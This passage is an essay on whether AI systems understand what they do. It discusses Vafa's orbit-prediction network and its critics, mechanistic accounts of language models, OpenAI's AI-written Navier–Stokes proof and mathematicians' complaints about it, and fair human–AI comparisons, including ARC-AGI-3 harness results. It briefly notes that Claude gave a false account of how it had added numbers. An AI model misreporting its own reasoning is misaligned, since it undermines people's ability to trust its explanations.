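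They then tested the law of gravity directly. According to Newton, the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. They gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on orbits from our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and ran it on five different samples of the network's predictions. It found five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all, and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

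A formula-finding program always returns a formula, so results this strange more likely mean that no simple law fits the network's predictions than that the network had learned five laws of gravity. The method could find the right law when the predictions followed one. Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar examples. They recovered Newton's law all five times.

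### Objections to the orbit study

Vafa and colleagues largely addressed one possible objection, that the network had no way to learn the planets' masses. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, but the force depends on it. In the larger test, they included two points from every test orbit in the new training data, so that only the distance changed over the rest of each orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal how heavy each one is. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, is still wrong, although it correctly makes the force weaken with distance.

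*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the network therefore represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which positions were close together. In its internal representation, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't calculate a force that depends on distance.

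Liu and colleagues trained new networks on a simpler problem with one planet and ordinary numerical coordinates. They added small errors to the inputs so that the networks would learn to recover from mistakes. What these networks learned depended on how much of the orbit they could see:

| Positions visible | How well a probe recovered the shape of the ellipse | How well a probe recovered the force |
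|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A score of 1 is perfect. With a long view of the past, a network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. With only the last two positions, it represented the force, as Newton's theory requires. Simple physics explains much of the second result. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²

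The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one, which contains the acceleration a, bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to compute that last term to predict accurately, and the acceleration is proportional to the force. So Liu and colleagues may have shown that a network with this restricted input can hardly predict accurately without representing the force. They also relied on probes, and a network that represents force might still fail to use it in a new task. Vafa's test measures whether it does use it.

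Their work ties the original failure to a particular network and a particular kind of input, so the failure doesn't show that prediction can never lead a network to a physical law. It also raises the question of whether a test of understanding should require Newton's law. Kepler would have failed such a test, yet few people would say he understood nothing about planets. The networks with the longer view also predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone did not favor Newton's description.

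Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the task to three language models whose training data certainly covered Newton's law: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 points on a planet's orbit, with the force given for ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. They mostly did badly. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise a law they had learned.

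A later look inside Vafa's Manhattan model supports this kind of caution. Vafa had concluded from the model's routes that it had no real map of the city, but Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in its internal numbers. On journeys that were unusually long or had frequent detours, the model marked its position on the map too weakly, lost track of it and made an impossible turn. The routes were no better than Vafa had said, but the errors came from how the model used its map.

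### Three accounts of what models have

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three tiers. In the first, a model has a single feature that covers the different ways something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, can appear. In the second, it links features to match facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and keeps track of changes in those facts. In the third, it has a compact circuit that replaces many separate facts. The diagnosis seems to belong to the second tier and modular addition to the third. On this account, a model should fail when a task needs a higher tier than it has reached for that subject. For example, a model with many medical facts but no principles connecting them should do well on textbook cases and badly on a patient with a new combination of symptoms.

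Freeborn thinks that neural networks often do understand things, by his definition, but that their understanding is usually "fractured". Their internal quantities often don't correspond to the natural ones, such as mass and distance, and their skill consists of pieces that each work only locally. His argument starts from how common networks calculate. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within region k its output is

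f(x) = Aₖx + bₖ

where Aₖ and bₖ are fixed numbers for that region. The network approximates a curve by joining many straight pieces. Suppose one has learned the periods of pendulums up to two metres long, and its last piece passes through the right values at one and two metres. For a nine-metre pendulum, it will continue the straight line and predict about 8.7 seconds, when the right answer is about 6.0. On this account, a network should fail outside the range of its training data, and when a new task requires it to combine pieces that it learned separately. Freeborn is wary of applying this directly to language models. He thinks one should first ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world.

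In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and know only what earlier jurors left in notes. Some notes are expert, others are foolish, and nobody is in charge, but the jury still has to return one verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each token a model produces. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one mechanism goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while another goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

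On this account, a model can fail even though it contains a sound method. The method may stay inactive or work from a garbled version of the question, as in the Manhattan example. The model may have too little room to calculate before it must answer, or less reliable mechanisms may outweigh the sound one. Rai and colleagues (2025) found such outweighing in models that made mistakes when closing brackets, and strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from almost zero to nearly 100%. A model can also succeed while using an unsound method. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive, and it did so reliably, partly by using which actor the review named.

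All three accounts can explain why Llama computes 30 and then fails to say "June". It might have a principle for adding but only scattered facts about how totals match months. The adding and the converting might be separate pieces that don't fit together well. Or the adder might be sound but stop determining the answer in later layers. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to try to repair a failure without teaching the model anything new. If strengthening something already inside the model fixes the failure, as it did with the brackets, the model already had a sound method. The orbit network seems to fit Freeborn's account better, because a network with jumbled distances probably has no hidden law of gravity to strengthen. So each account may be right about some failures and wrong about others.

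### Is it fair to look inside only the machine?

According to Queloz and Beckmann, a model understands what it is doing if its output comes from sound internal mechanisms that the case has activated correctly and that control the result. Nobody examines a doctor's neurons before trusting her diagnosis, so the standard would be uneven if a model had to show researchers such mechanisms before anyone would say that it understood, while a doctor needed only good results. But a similar definition can apply to the doctor, whose diagnosis should also come from something in her brain that tracks how diseases work, and not from a guess or a patient's resemblance to someone she treated last week. The criterion is then the same for both, even if the tests differ.

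Brains also use several mechanisms at once. Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple parts. Language models are less likely to accept a logically valid argument when it contains implausible claims, and psychologists have long known that people make a similar mistake. So a mixture of good and bad mechanisms can't by itself show that a system doesn't understand.

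Queloz and Beckmann accept that brains also use a mix of mechanisms, but reply that people's abilities go together more reliably. A doctor who explains preeclampsia well can usually recognise it too, however her brain does so. Claude's account of its addition and GPT-4o's failed rhyme suggest that inferring one ability from another is riskier for a language model. Looking inside the model is a way to make up for that missing evidence.

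The reply works well for experienced doctors but less well for people in general, as Chi's A students and many bicycle owners showed. It is also a claim about how well one ability predicts another, so it gives us a reason to check models more carefully but doesn't show that they understand less. That reason may not last, because most of the evidence comes from small or older models, and Queloz and Beckmann themselves say that more room for written reasoning can help a model use methods it already has. If researchers found that a newer model's explanations, predictions and diagnoses succeeded and failed together as reliably as an experienced doctor's, they would have no more need to examine the model's internals than to scan the doctor's brain.

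## A case from working mathematics: proofs that are correct but hard to learn from

A right answer in medicine leaves room for doubt about the reasoning behind it. Software can check every step of a mathematical proof, but people may still not understand why the result is true. Mathematicians have complained about such proofs for decades, and in September 2026 they began complaining about one that an AI system had written.

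### Two proofs about sums of squares

Avigad uses a much smaller example to show what a correct proof can leave out. Diophantus, a Greek mathematician, noticed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if two numbers are each the sum of two whole-number squares, so is their product.

One proof needs only school algebra. Suppose the numbers are a² + b² and c² + d². Multiply them, then subtract 2abcd in one place and add it back in another:

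(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

For 5 and 13, we have a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, which gives 4² + 7² = 65. Every line is easy to check, but a reader may wonder why anyone would think of 2abcd. Avigad says this proof leaves the result mysterious.

The other proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Multiplying a + bi by its conjugate, a − bi, gives a² + b², which mathematicians call the norm of a + bi. So a sum of two squares is the same thing as the norm of a Gaussian integer.

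Since −i is also a square root of −1, a correct calculation stays correct if you replace i with −i throughout. The conjugate of a product is therefore the product of the conjugates, and it follows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms:

N(αβ) = N(α)N(β)

That proves the theorem, because the right side is the product of two sums of squares and the left side is a single sum of squares. For example, 5 is the norm of 2 + i and 13 is the norm of 3 + 2i. Their product is 4 + 7i, whose norm is 4² + 7² = 65. But 13 is also the norm of 3 − 2i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, whose norm is 8² + 1² = 65. The proof accounts for both ways that Diophantus found to write 65 as a sum of two squares.

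The second proof also explains the 2abcd, since ac − bd and ad + bc are the real and imaginary parts of (a + bi)(c + di). It helps with new questions too, such as whether multiplying two numbers of the form a² + 2b², like 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², gives another number of that form. A reader who understood the proof can replace i with √−2 and multiply 1 + √−2 by 3 + √−2 to get 1 + 4√−2, so 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². Avigad reports that even experts get a warm feeling from the second proof, but a better test of understanding is whether a reader can extend it to a² + 2b².

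Henri Poincaré wrote that most people who study a proof want to know whether each step is correct and also why the steps come in that order. Avigad adds that mathematicians often check a proof line by line without feeling that they fully understand it. He cites Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, who argue that understanding a proof requires seeing the plan behind it and being able to reconstruct how someone could have arrived at it. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, similarly wrote that people new to computers might print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they had wanted understanding and not a printout.

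### What OpenAI's system proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid doesn't compress. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. Proving any one of four statements, labeled A to D, would win the prize. In A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, some flow breaks down when a smooth force acts on it.

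On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. Its energy stays finite, but its speed grows without limit within a finite time. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up.

You can make any motion satisfy the equation by setting the force f to whatever is left over when you put that motion in. But if the speed becomes infinite, the leftover force normally does too. The hard part is finding a motion whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

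About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, worked on the proof for 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof to come from an AI model, if it survives further scrutiny.

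Lean checks that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that this statement matches the problem being solved. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) reported that no refereed independent verification existed by 12 September and that versions A and B remained untouched. Ten days later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported a consensus among mathematicians that the proof was correct. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

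The mathematicians Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster have since claimed a stronger result in a 79-page paper posted on 20 November, that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. A few days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the Lean statement matched the problem, and that a numerical certificate the proof depends on was still unreleased.

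### Why mathematicians said they had learned little

OpenAI's manuscript is 166 pages long. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Buckmaster, who had been working towards a similar result and was in a public dispute with OpenAI, called it "a terribly written paper". He is not a neutral judge, but he also admitted that he and Alpöge had rushed out badly written papers of their own.

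NPR's headline is too strong, since people did learn that smooth forcing can make a flow break down. They now know to stop trying to prove the opposite. But they lacked an idea of why it happens that they could use elsewhere.

Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Maynard, published a statement on 11 September about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had called the Millennium problems "lighthouses" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he worried that even a rumour of progress can now prompt a huge AI effort that solves a problem before the original research project reaches its full potential. On this view, people lose the understanding they would have gained by working towards the answer, even if someone later explains the proof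 well.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check without understanding the argument. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to each other, connect with what they know and use to make progress. They say that OpenAI has supplied an answer, but that it is not yet clear whether it has supplied a solution, which would need both kinds of proof. They point out that the Clay Institute wanted a proof of Navier–Stokes because it would give "not only certitude, but also understanding".

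The distinction is useful, but intelligibility comes in degrees and depends on the reader. The algebraic proof about sums of squares is easy to follow but leaves out something that the Gaussian integers supply. A manuscript can also become intelligible without being changed, once somebody writes a good introduction to its methods. So whether OpenAI's manuscript counts as a solution may depend partly on what other people do with it.

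Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, counts that later work as part of solving a problem. Someone has to generate a proof, verify it and write a clear exposition. Other mathematicians then have to digest it, which means accepting it and working its ideas into their own research. Finally, the result has to enter the textbooks in its most natural form, a stage he calls canonicalization. Tao warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI systems speed up the early stages and people can't keep up with the later ones. In the essay, published three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, he also warns that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain.

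### Did the system understand its own proof?

The complaints about the manuscript concern whether it helps people understand the mathematics, which is a separate question from whether OpenAI's system understood what it proved. A mathematician can understand a theorem deeply and explain it so badly that no reader understands it, and a good textbook can help readers understand a theorem even though the book has no understanding itself.

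People show what they have gained from the proof when they explain it to one another, shorten it and use its methods on other problems. An examiner could test what the system understood by asking it to do the same, for example to explain the main idea in a page, identify the steps that would fail if the force had to be zero, or find a simpler route to one of the lemmas. The examiner would need to check the answers, since Claude's false account of how it had added two numbers shows that a fluent explanation may not describe what a model did. Outsiders could not run this test in September, because OpenAI had not released the model.

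Some indirect evidence favours the system, because blind search can't explain its success. A hundred yes-or-no choices have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, while the agents wrote about 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens on this problem. They must have had some way of telling promising steps from hopeless ones, and Avigad thinks that this is what understanding does for a mathematician. The argument would be weaker if the agents could test each choice separately, because a hundred choices would then take at most 200 trials, but in a long proof some bad choices cause trouble only many pages later.

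The agents may also have reused a method. A smaller group of agents had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Adapting the solution to a fluid with viscosity would be good evidence of understanding, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much of the method carried over.

We also need to say who or what should get any credit for understanding. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents to the most promising one and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Perhaps no single agent could have explained the whole argument. In that case, the understanding would belong to the agents as a group, as it might in a large scientific collaboration, or to the agents together with the people directing them.

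The poor writing counts only slightly against the system. The manuscript may be hard to read because the agents were working towards a correct proof and nobody gave them time to write it well. But if the system couldn't say which steps mattered even when asked, it would fail the test Poincaré describes.

Human authors can fail the same test. On the day of the second Navier–Stokes claim, Alpöge also posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was right. By late November, nobody outside the project had reported checking that the Lean statement correctly expressed the hypothesis.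 If the proof is correct, a skilled mathematician has helped prove a theorem without fully understanding the proof, though nobody would conclude that he doesn't understand mathematics.

### Computer proofs and difficult authors

Correct but unhelpful proofs existed long before language models. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a long but finite list of cases and had a computer check them. Thurston thought the controversy that followed showed how much people wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Appel and Haken could explain why checking the list was enough. But if you asked why every case worked, they could say little more than that the computer had tried them all, much as Sam can say only that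 changing the mass made no difference to his simulated pendulum.

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computation. The proof was intelligible but hard to check, according to De Toffoli and Duede, so Hales started a project called Flyspeck to verify it formally. People had the ideas behind the proof but needed software to be certain it was correct. Other programs settle combinatorial problems with proofs that take up terabytes, which is too long for anyone to read.

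Quanta Magazine's *Computer Proof ‘Blows Up’ Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (2022) reported that two mathematicians had shown that a version of the Euler equations can break down. Their 177-page proof came out of a decade of research and relied heavily on computers. Other mathematicians were still checking it a month later.

Proofs that people write without computers can also be hard to follow. Tao's essay includes a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes he made when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. Thurston had the opposite fault. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn cited one of his theorems as an example of a great insight with proofs so incomplete that it could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

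So a proof that few people can follow doesn't show that its author lacked understanding. It still matters that readers could write to Bourgain or attend his lectures. They also had good reason to expect ideas worth the effort in his papers, because his earlier ones had contained them. OpenAI's unreleased system had no such record, and a mathematician deciding whether to spend a month on 166 pages would reasonably consider that.

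### Rewriting the proof

The obvious reply to the complaints is that bad writing can be fixed. De Toffoli and Duede themselves think future AI systems will probably produce proofs that are both certified and intelligible. In a 2026 test that Tao describes, referees who judged exposition as well as correctness already passed AI solutions to seven of ten research problems. People's first proofs are normally poorly explained too. In the nineteenth century, Richard Dedekind published four versions of one of his proofs, and Avigad and Morris traced ninety years of revisions to a theorem about primes that Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet first published in 1837.

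People began to rewrite OpenAI's proof within weeks. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), by Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai, appeared in September and covers the design of the vortex. *Part II* (2026) completed the account in November. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, but they introduce a simpler model of the vortex's core, drop some intermediate steps and explain how the method relates to earlier ones.

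Their explanation of the central mechanism shows what a good rewriting can add. The vortex nearly satisfies the equations by itself, but some of the momentum needed to balance them is missing in a ring around its axis. The proof supplies the missing momentum by adding pulses, which are small, rapidly oscillating currents. A pulse's velocity averages to roughly zero, but the momentum it carries does not, because that momentum depends on the product of two velocities, which stays positive if both change sign together.

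Multiplying a pulse's strength by a multiplies the momentum it carries by a². Since a² is never negative, a pulse can carry momentum in one direction but not in the opposite one. The proof uses two families of pulses with different directions, so they can supply only momentum that points between the two. This is why the proof requires the vortex's missing momentum to lie within that range. Without this explanation, a reader could check that the vortex meets the condition but not see why the proof needs it.

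The first pulses leave small errors, which may point in any direction. The proof corrects them by adjusting the strength of the pulses from a to a + b:

(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b²

If a is 1 and b is −0.1, the three terms are 1, −0.2 and 0.01. The middle term can be positive or negative, so it can correct errors that the original pulses could not. The 0.01 is a new, smaller error, which the next round reduces. Repeating this leaves a force that is smooth even at the moment the speed becomes infinite.

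Lei and Ren's rewriting runs to at least 280 pages across two papers, compared with 166 for OpenAI's original. The longer version can still be an improvement even if understanding is compression, because a short text does not help readers who can't unpack it. Someone who has grasped the idea about a² and 2ab can reconstruct much of the plan without remembering either version.

Tao doubts that better writing by AI systems would solve the whole problem. When people write up a proof, the parts that gave them trouble often contain an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a clumsy change of notation, and readers can see from these where to slow down. An AI system may remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. He says the resulting text is "easy to read and hard to learn from". This worry is plausible, but the problem seems partly fixable, since an author who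 knows which steps are hard can say so.

The best evidence that people are learning from the proof is what they can now do with it. Citing the theorem shows little, because anyone can rely on a result without following its proof. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* uses the proof's coordinates to re-examine an older solution, which requires understanding only part of the construction. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) studies which forces cause a breakdown, but GPT Astra helped develop and check its arguments, so it is harder to say how much of the understanding is human. The most telling case is *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), in which Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol consider what happens to flows of this kind if the force is analytic. This is a stricter condition than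 smoothness, under which the force near any point determines it everywhere else. They prove that a class of such flows does not break down, which answers a what-if question about OpenAI's construction in the same month that the proof appeared.

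## Comparing AI systems and human experts with equal tools

About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's proof about fluids, a total of about 880,000 hours. A mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to match that. The proof may be good evidence that the agents understood something about fluids, but it can't show whether they understood more than a mathematician does, because no mathematician has had comparable resources. To compare them, an examiner would have to give both sides equal tools, meaning the same information and instruments and a stated budget of time or money.

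### What an examiner can make equal

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether Ruth or a language model better understands an unfamiliar pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band. Both should start with the same information in the same format, and both should have the same tools. If Ruth watches a video and the model reads a table of measurements, one may do worse only because of the format. If the model can write and run code, it could simulate the rubber band, so Ruth should have a computer too.

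A computer won't help Ruth much if she can't program. According to de Jong and De Haro, how well someone has to understand a device depends on whether they want to operate it, design it or find new uses for it. For this comparison, being able to operate the computer is enough, so Ruth needn't know how a processor works. But she should have practised enough to write a short simulation, and the model should have been trained to use the tools in its harness.

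Budgets are harder to match. A model can write out far more working in an hour than Ruth can, so a shared time limit favours the model. The effect of a shared spending limit depends on wages and developers' prices, which can change without either side understanding any more or less. The examiner could instead limit how many times each side may set the pendulum swinging. That would measure how much each can learn from the same amount of experience, which seems closer to understanding than speed or cost, although it wouldn't limit how long a machine can calculate between swings. Since no single budget suits every purpose, researchers should publish figures for time, money and number of swings.

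Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. Suppose a model solves one in ten problems of a certain kind. If twenty copies try the same problem and their mistakes are independent, at least one will solve it about 88% of the time. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower. Someone or something also has to pick out the right answer. Software such as Lean can do this for a proof, but a doctor with twenty conflicting diagnoses may be no better off than with one. The examiner should therefore test a single copy, or let twenty people try the problem with the same means of checking their answers.

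If copies share their work, the examiner may have to judge them as a group. Delarivière (2020) argues in *Collective Understanding* that groups of people can sometimes count as understanding something in their own right. If so, we can't deny that a group of agents understands something merely because it is a group. But the natural comparison for 10,000 agents is a research institute, not one professor. Chen and colleagues point out that even a single copy can be hard to identify. A product that looks like one model may send each question to one of several models, and if outsiders can't tell which, they may have to judge the product as a whole.

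Ruth might also use her computer to ask the model and copy its answers, in which case the examiner would learn nothing about her. So the examiner should either block her access to the model or add a third test in which she and the model work together.

### What each side has already read

No examiner can give a person and a large language model equal backgrounds. Someone who read eight hours a day for seventy years, at 250 words a minute, would read about three billion words. Developers train large language models on thousands of times as much text. But Ruth has had experiences that a model trained on text has not, such as pushing swings, carrying full buckets and stretching rubber bands.

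Forecasting contests ask about the future, so neither people nor programs can have read the answers. Both can enter the same contest, with the same deadline and access to the same news. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the probability an entrant gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An entrant who gives an event an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The penalty measures how close forecasts come to the outcomes, but an entrant could do well by copying the odds from a betting market. To find out whether entrants know what makes an event likely, the organisers would also have to ask what-if questions, such as how the forecast would change if unemployment rose.

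Unsolved mathematical problems are another way to avoid memorised answers, and organisers can give each side the same budget per problem. A successful proof is evidence that its author can connect known results. But a problem that everyone thinks is unsolved may have a solution in a forgotten journal, which a model is more likely than a mathematician to have read. The same few hundred dollars might also pay for one day of a mathematician's time or for many separate attempts by a model.

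A third option is for an examiner to make up a small world with its own rules, let people and models explore it, and then ask them to predict what will happen there or reach a goal. The best-known test of this kind uses computer games, and the models' results depend heavily on how much of their earlier work they can keep.

### Ruth with a notebook

In *Where is the understanding?*, Toon argues that for difficult subjects, pencil and paper can be part of a person's understanding. He imagines an aeronautical engineer who is asked about Dutch roll, a motion in which a plane's nose swings from side to side while its wings rock. She remembers the relevant principles and facts about the plane but can't connect them in her head, so she writes down some simplified equations, sketches a tilted plane, adds arrows around the wings and sketches the plane again a moment later. On paper she can see that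 if a crosswind turns the nose to the left, the right wing gets more lift and the plane rolls to the left.

Toon thinks we would not hesitate to say that she understands Dutch roll. She grasps the connections partly with her eyes and hands. Toon compares her to someone multiplying 567 by 843. Most people can't do this in their heads, but with paper they can break it into steps as simple as 3 × 7. He argues that if understanding had to take place without such help, we might have to conclude that scientists understand much less of the world than we think.

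The argument builds on a 1998 proposal by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a mind can extend beyond the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

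Toon considers the objection that by this standard almost anyone with an internet connection would understand Dutch roll. A man might have the web address of a university course on the subject and be able to work through it eventually. Clark and Chalmers exclude such cases by requiring that the person always has the device to hand, normally uses it, can easily get the information from it, and automatically trusts that information. The man fails these conditions because he would have to search through unfamiliar material and decide what to believe.

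Sam's simulator would meet the conditions if he carried it on his phone and always trusted it. He might then count as believing whatever periods it reports, as Otto believes the address in his notebook, but he still couldn't explain why the mass of the bob doesn't affect them. So the conditions help us decide which information belongs to a person, but they don't settle whether the person understands it. Unlike Sam, Toon's engineer can apply the principles to a new case if someone asks what would happen with swept-back wings. A person who blindly follows instructions probably couldn't.

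Toon also says we are less inclined to credit someone with understanding if they take a long time to answer. That would be a poor rule for comparing people with machines, because they work at such different speeds.

Other philosophers think that tools support thinking without becoming part of it. Robert Rupert, whose view Toon discusses, holds that paper may be crucial to long multiplication while the thinking stays in the head. An examiner doesn't need to settle this. On Toon's view, the test is of Ruth together with her notebook, while on Rupert's it is of Ruth, with the notebook as one of her working conditions. Either way, if Ruth can have a notebook, a model should have a place to save its own notes. It would be unfair to count the notebook as part of Ruth's mind but the saved notes as outside help for the model.

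### When the ability belongs to the tool

Tools make trouble for anyone who defines understanding by abilities. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The Mark of Understanding*, defend such a definition:

S understands X if S possesses sufficient abilities appropriate to X in context C.

On this definition, Sam seems to come to understand pendulums when he buys a simulator and to stop understanding them when its battery runs out. One could say the abilities belong to Sam and the simulator as a pair, but the definition includes no rule for deciding who has an ability. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove set that question aside and write that Toon's paper is the only one they can cite that addresses it directly.

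Delarivière and Van Kerkhove's account of abilities still helps. They hold that having an ability means that you would succeed in a range of circumstances, including some that never arise. A person with tape over her mouth can't explain anything, but she still understands, because she could explain it if someone removed the tape. Someone who has memorised a few answers succeeds in a narrow range of cases and fails in most others. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove say that his small success is genuine, and that his many failures show how little he understands.

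Taking a tool away can stop someone from showing what they understand, and adding one can give them the answers. An examiner could try to tell these cases apart by giving the same tool to other people. A beginner with Ruth's blank notebook would do no better on pendulums than before, but a beginner with Sam's simulator would soon do about as well as Sam. If a tool brings everyone to the same level, the success probably comes from the tool, whereas if it helps only people who already know the subject, it is probably letting them use what they know.

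Giving the same tool to a different user can be a misleading test, because some tools produce the whole answer but are hard to operate. A beginner might fail with a complicated simulator only because he couldn't find the right menu. A library also helps experts more than beginners, even though it contains many answers. So before the test, the examiner should also check what the tool contains.

This also applies to a model and its harness. A harness that saves the model's own notes is like a blank notebook, while one that comes with a method for solving the test problems is like Sam's simulator.

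### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the same model performed on the same games with two harnesses. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI tests, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. The games rely only on basic knowledge that the designers expect every player to have, in an attempt to offset differences in what people and models have read. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs. According to ARC Prize, people can solve all the games.

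The Standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it also preserves the reasoning from earlier moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long histories (OpenAI calls this "compaction") so that the model can keep using them. The table gives Astra's scores in September 2026 at different settings for how much it reasons, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

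| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

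TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. At the "none" setting there is presumably little earlier reasoning to preserve, so the condensed history may account for much of the gain. Equal budgets can also be hard to interpret. On the Standard harness, the best run was the cheapest and the most expensive run scored 35.2%, perhaps because a model that is making no progress keeps trying moves.

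The Standard harness puts Astra in roughly Otto's position, since Astra can rely only on what it chose to write down. The people who played the games kept their ordinary memories from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize, however, uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness.

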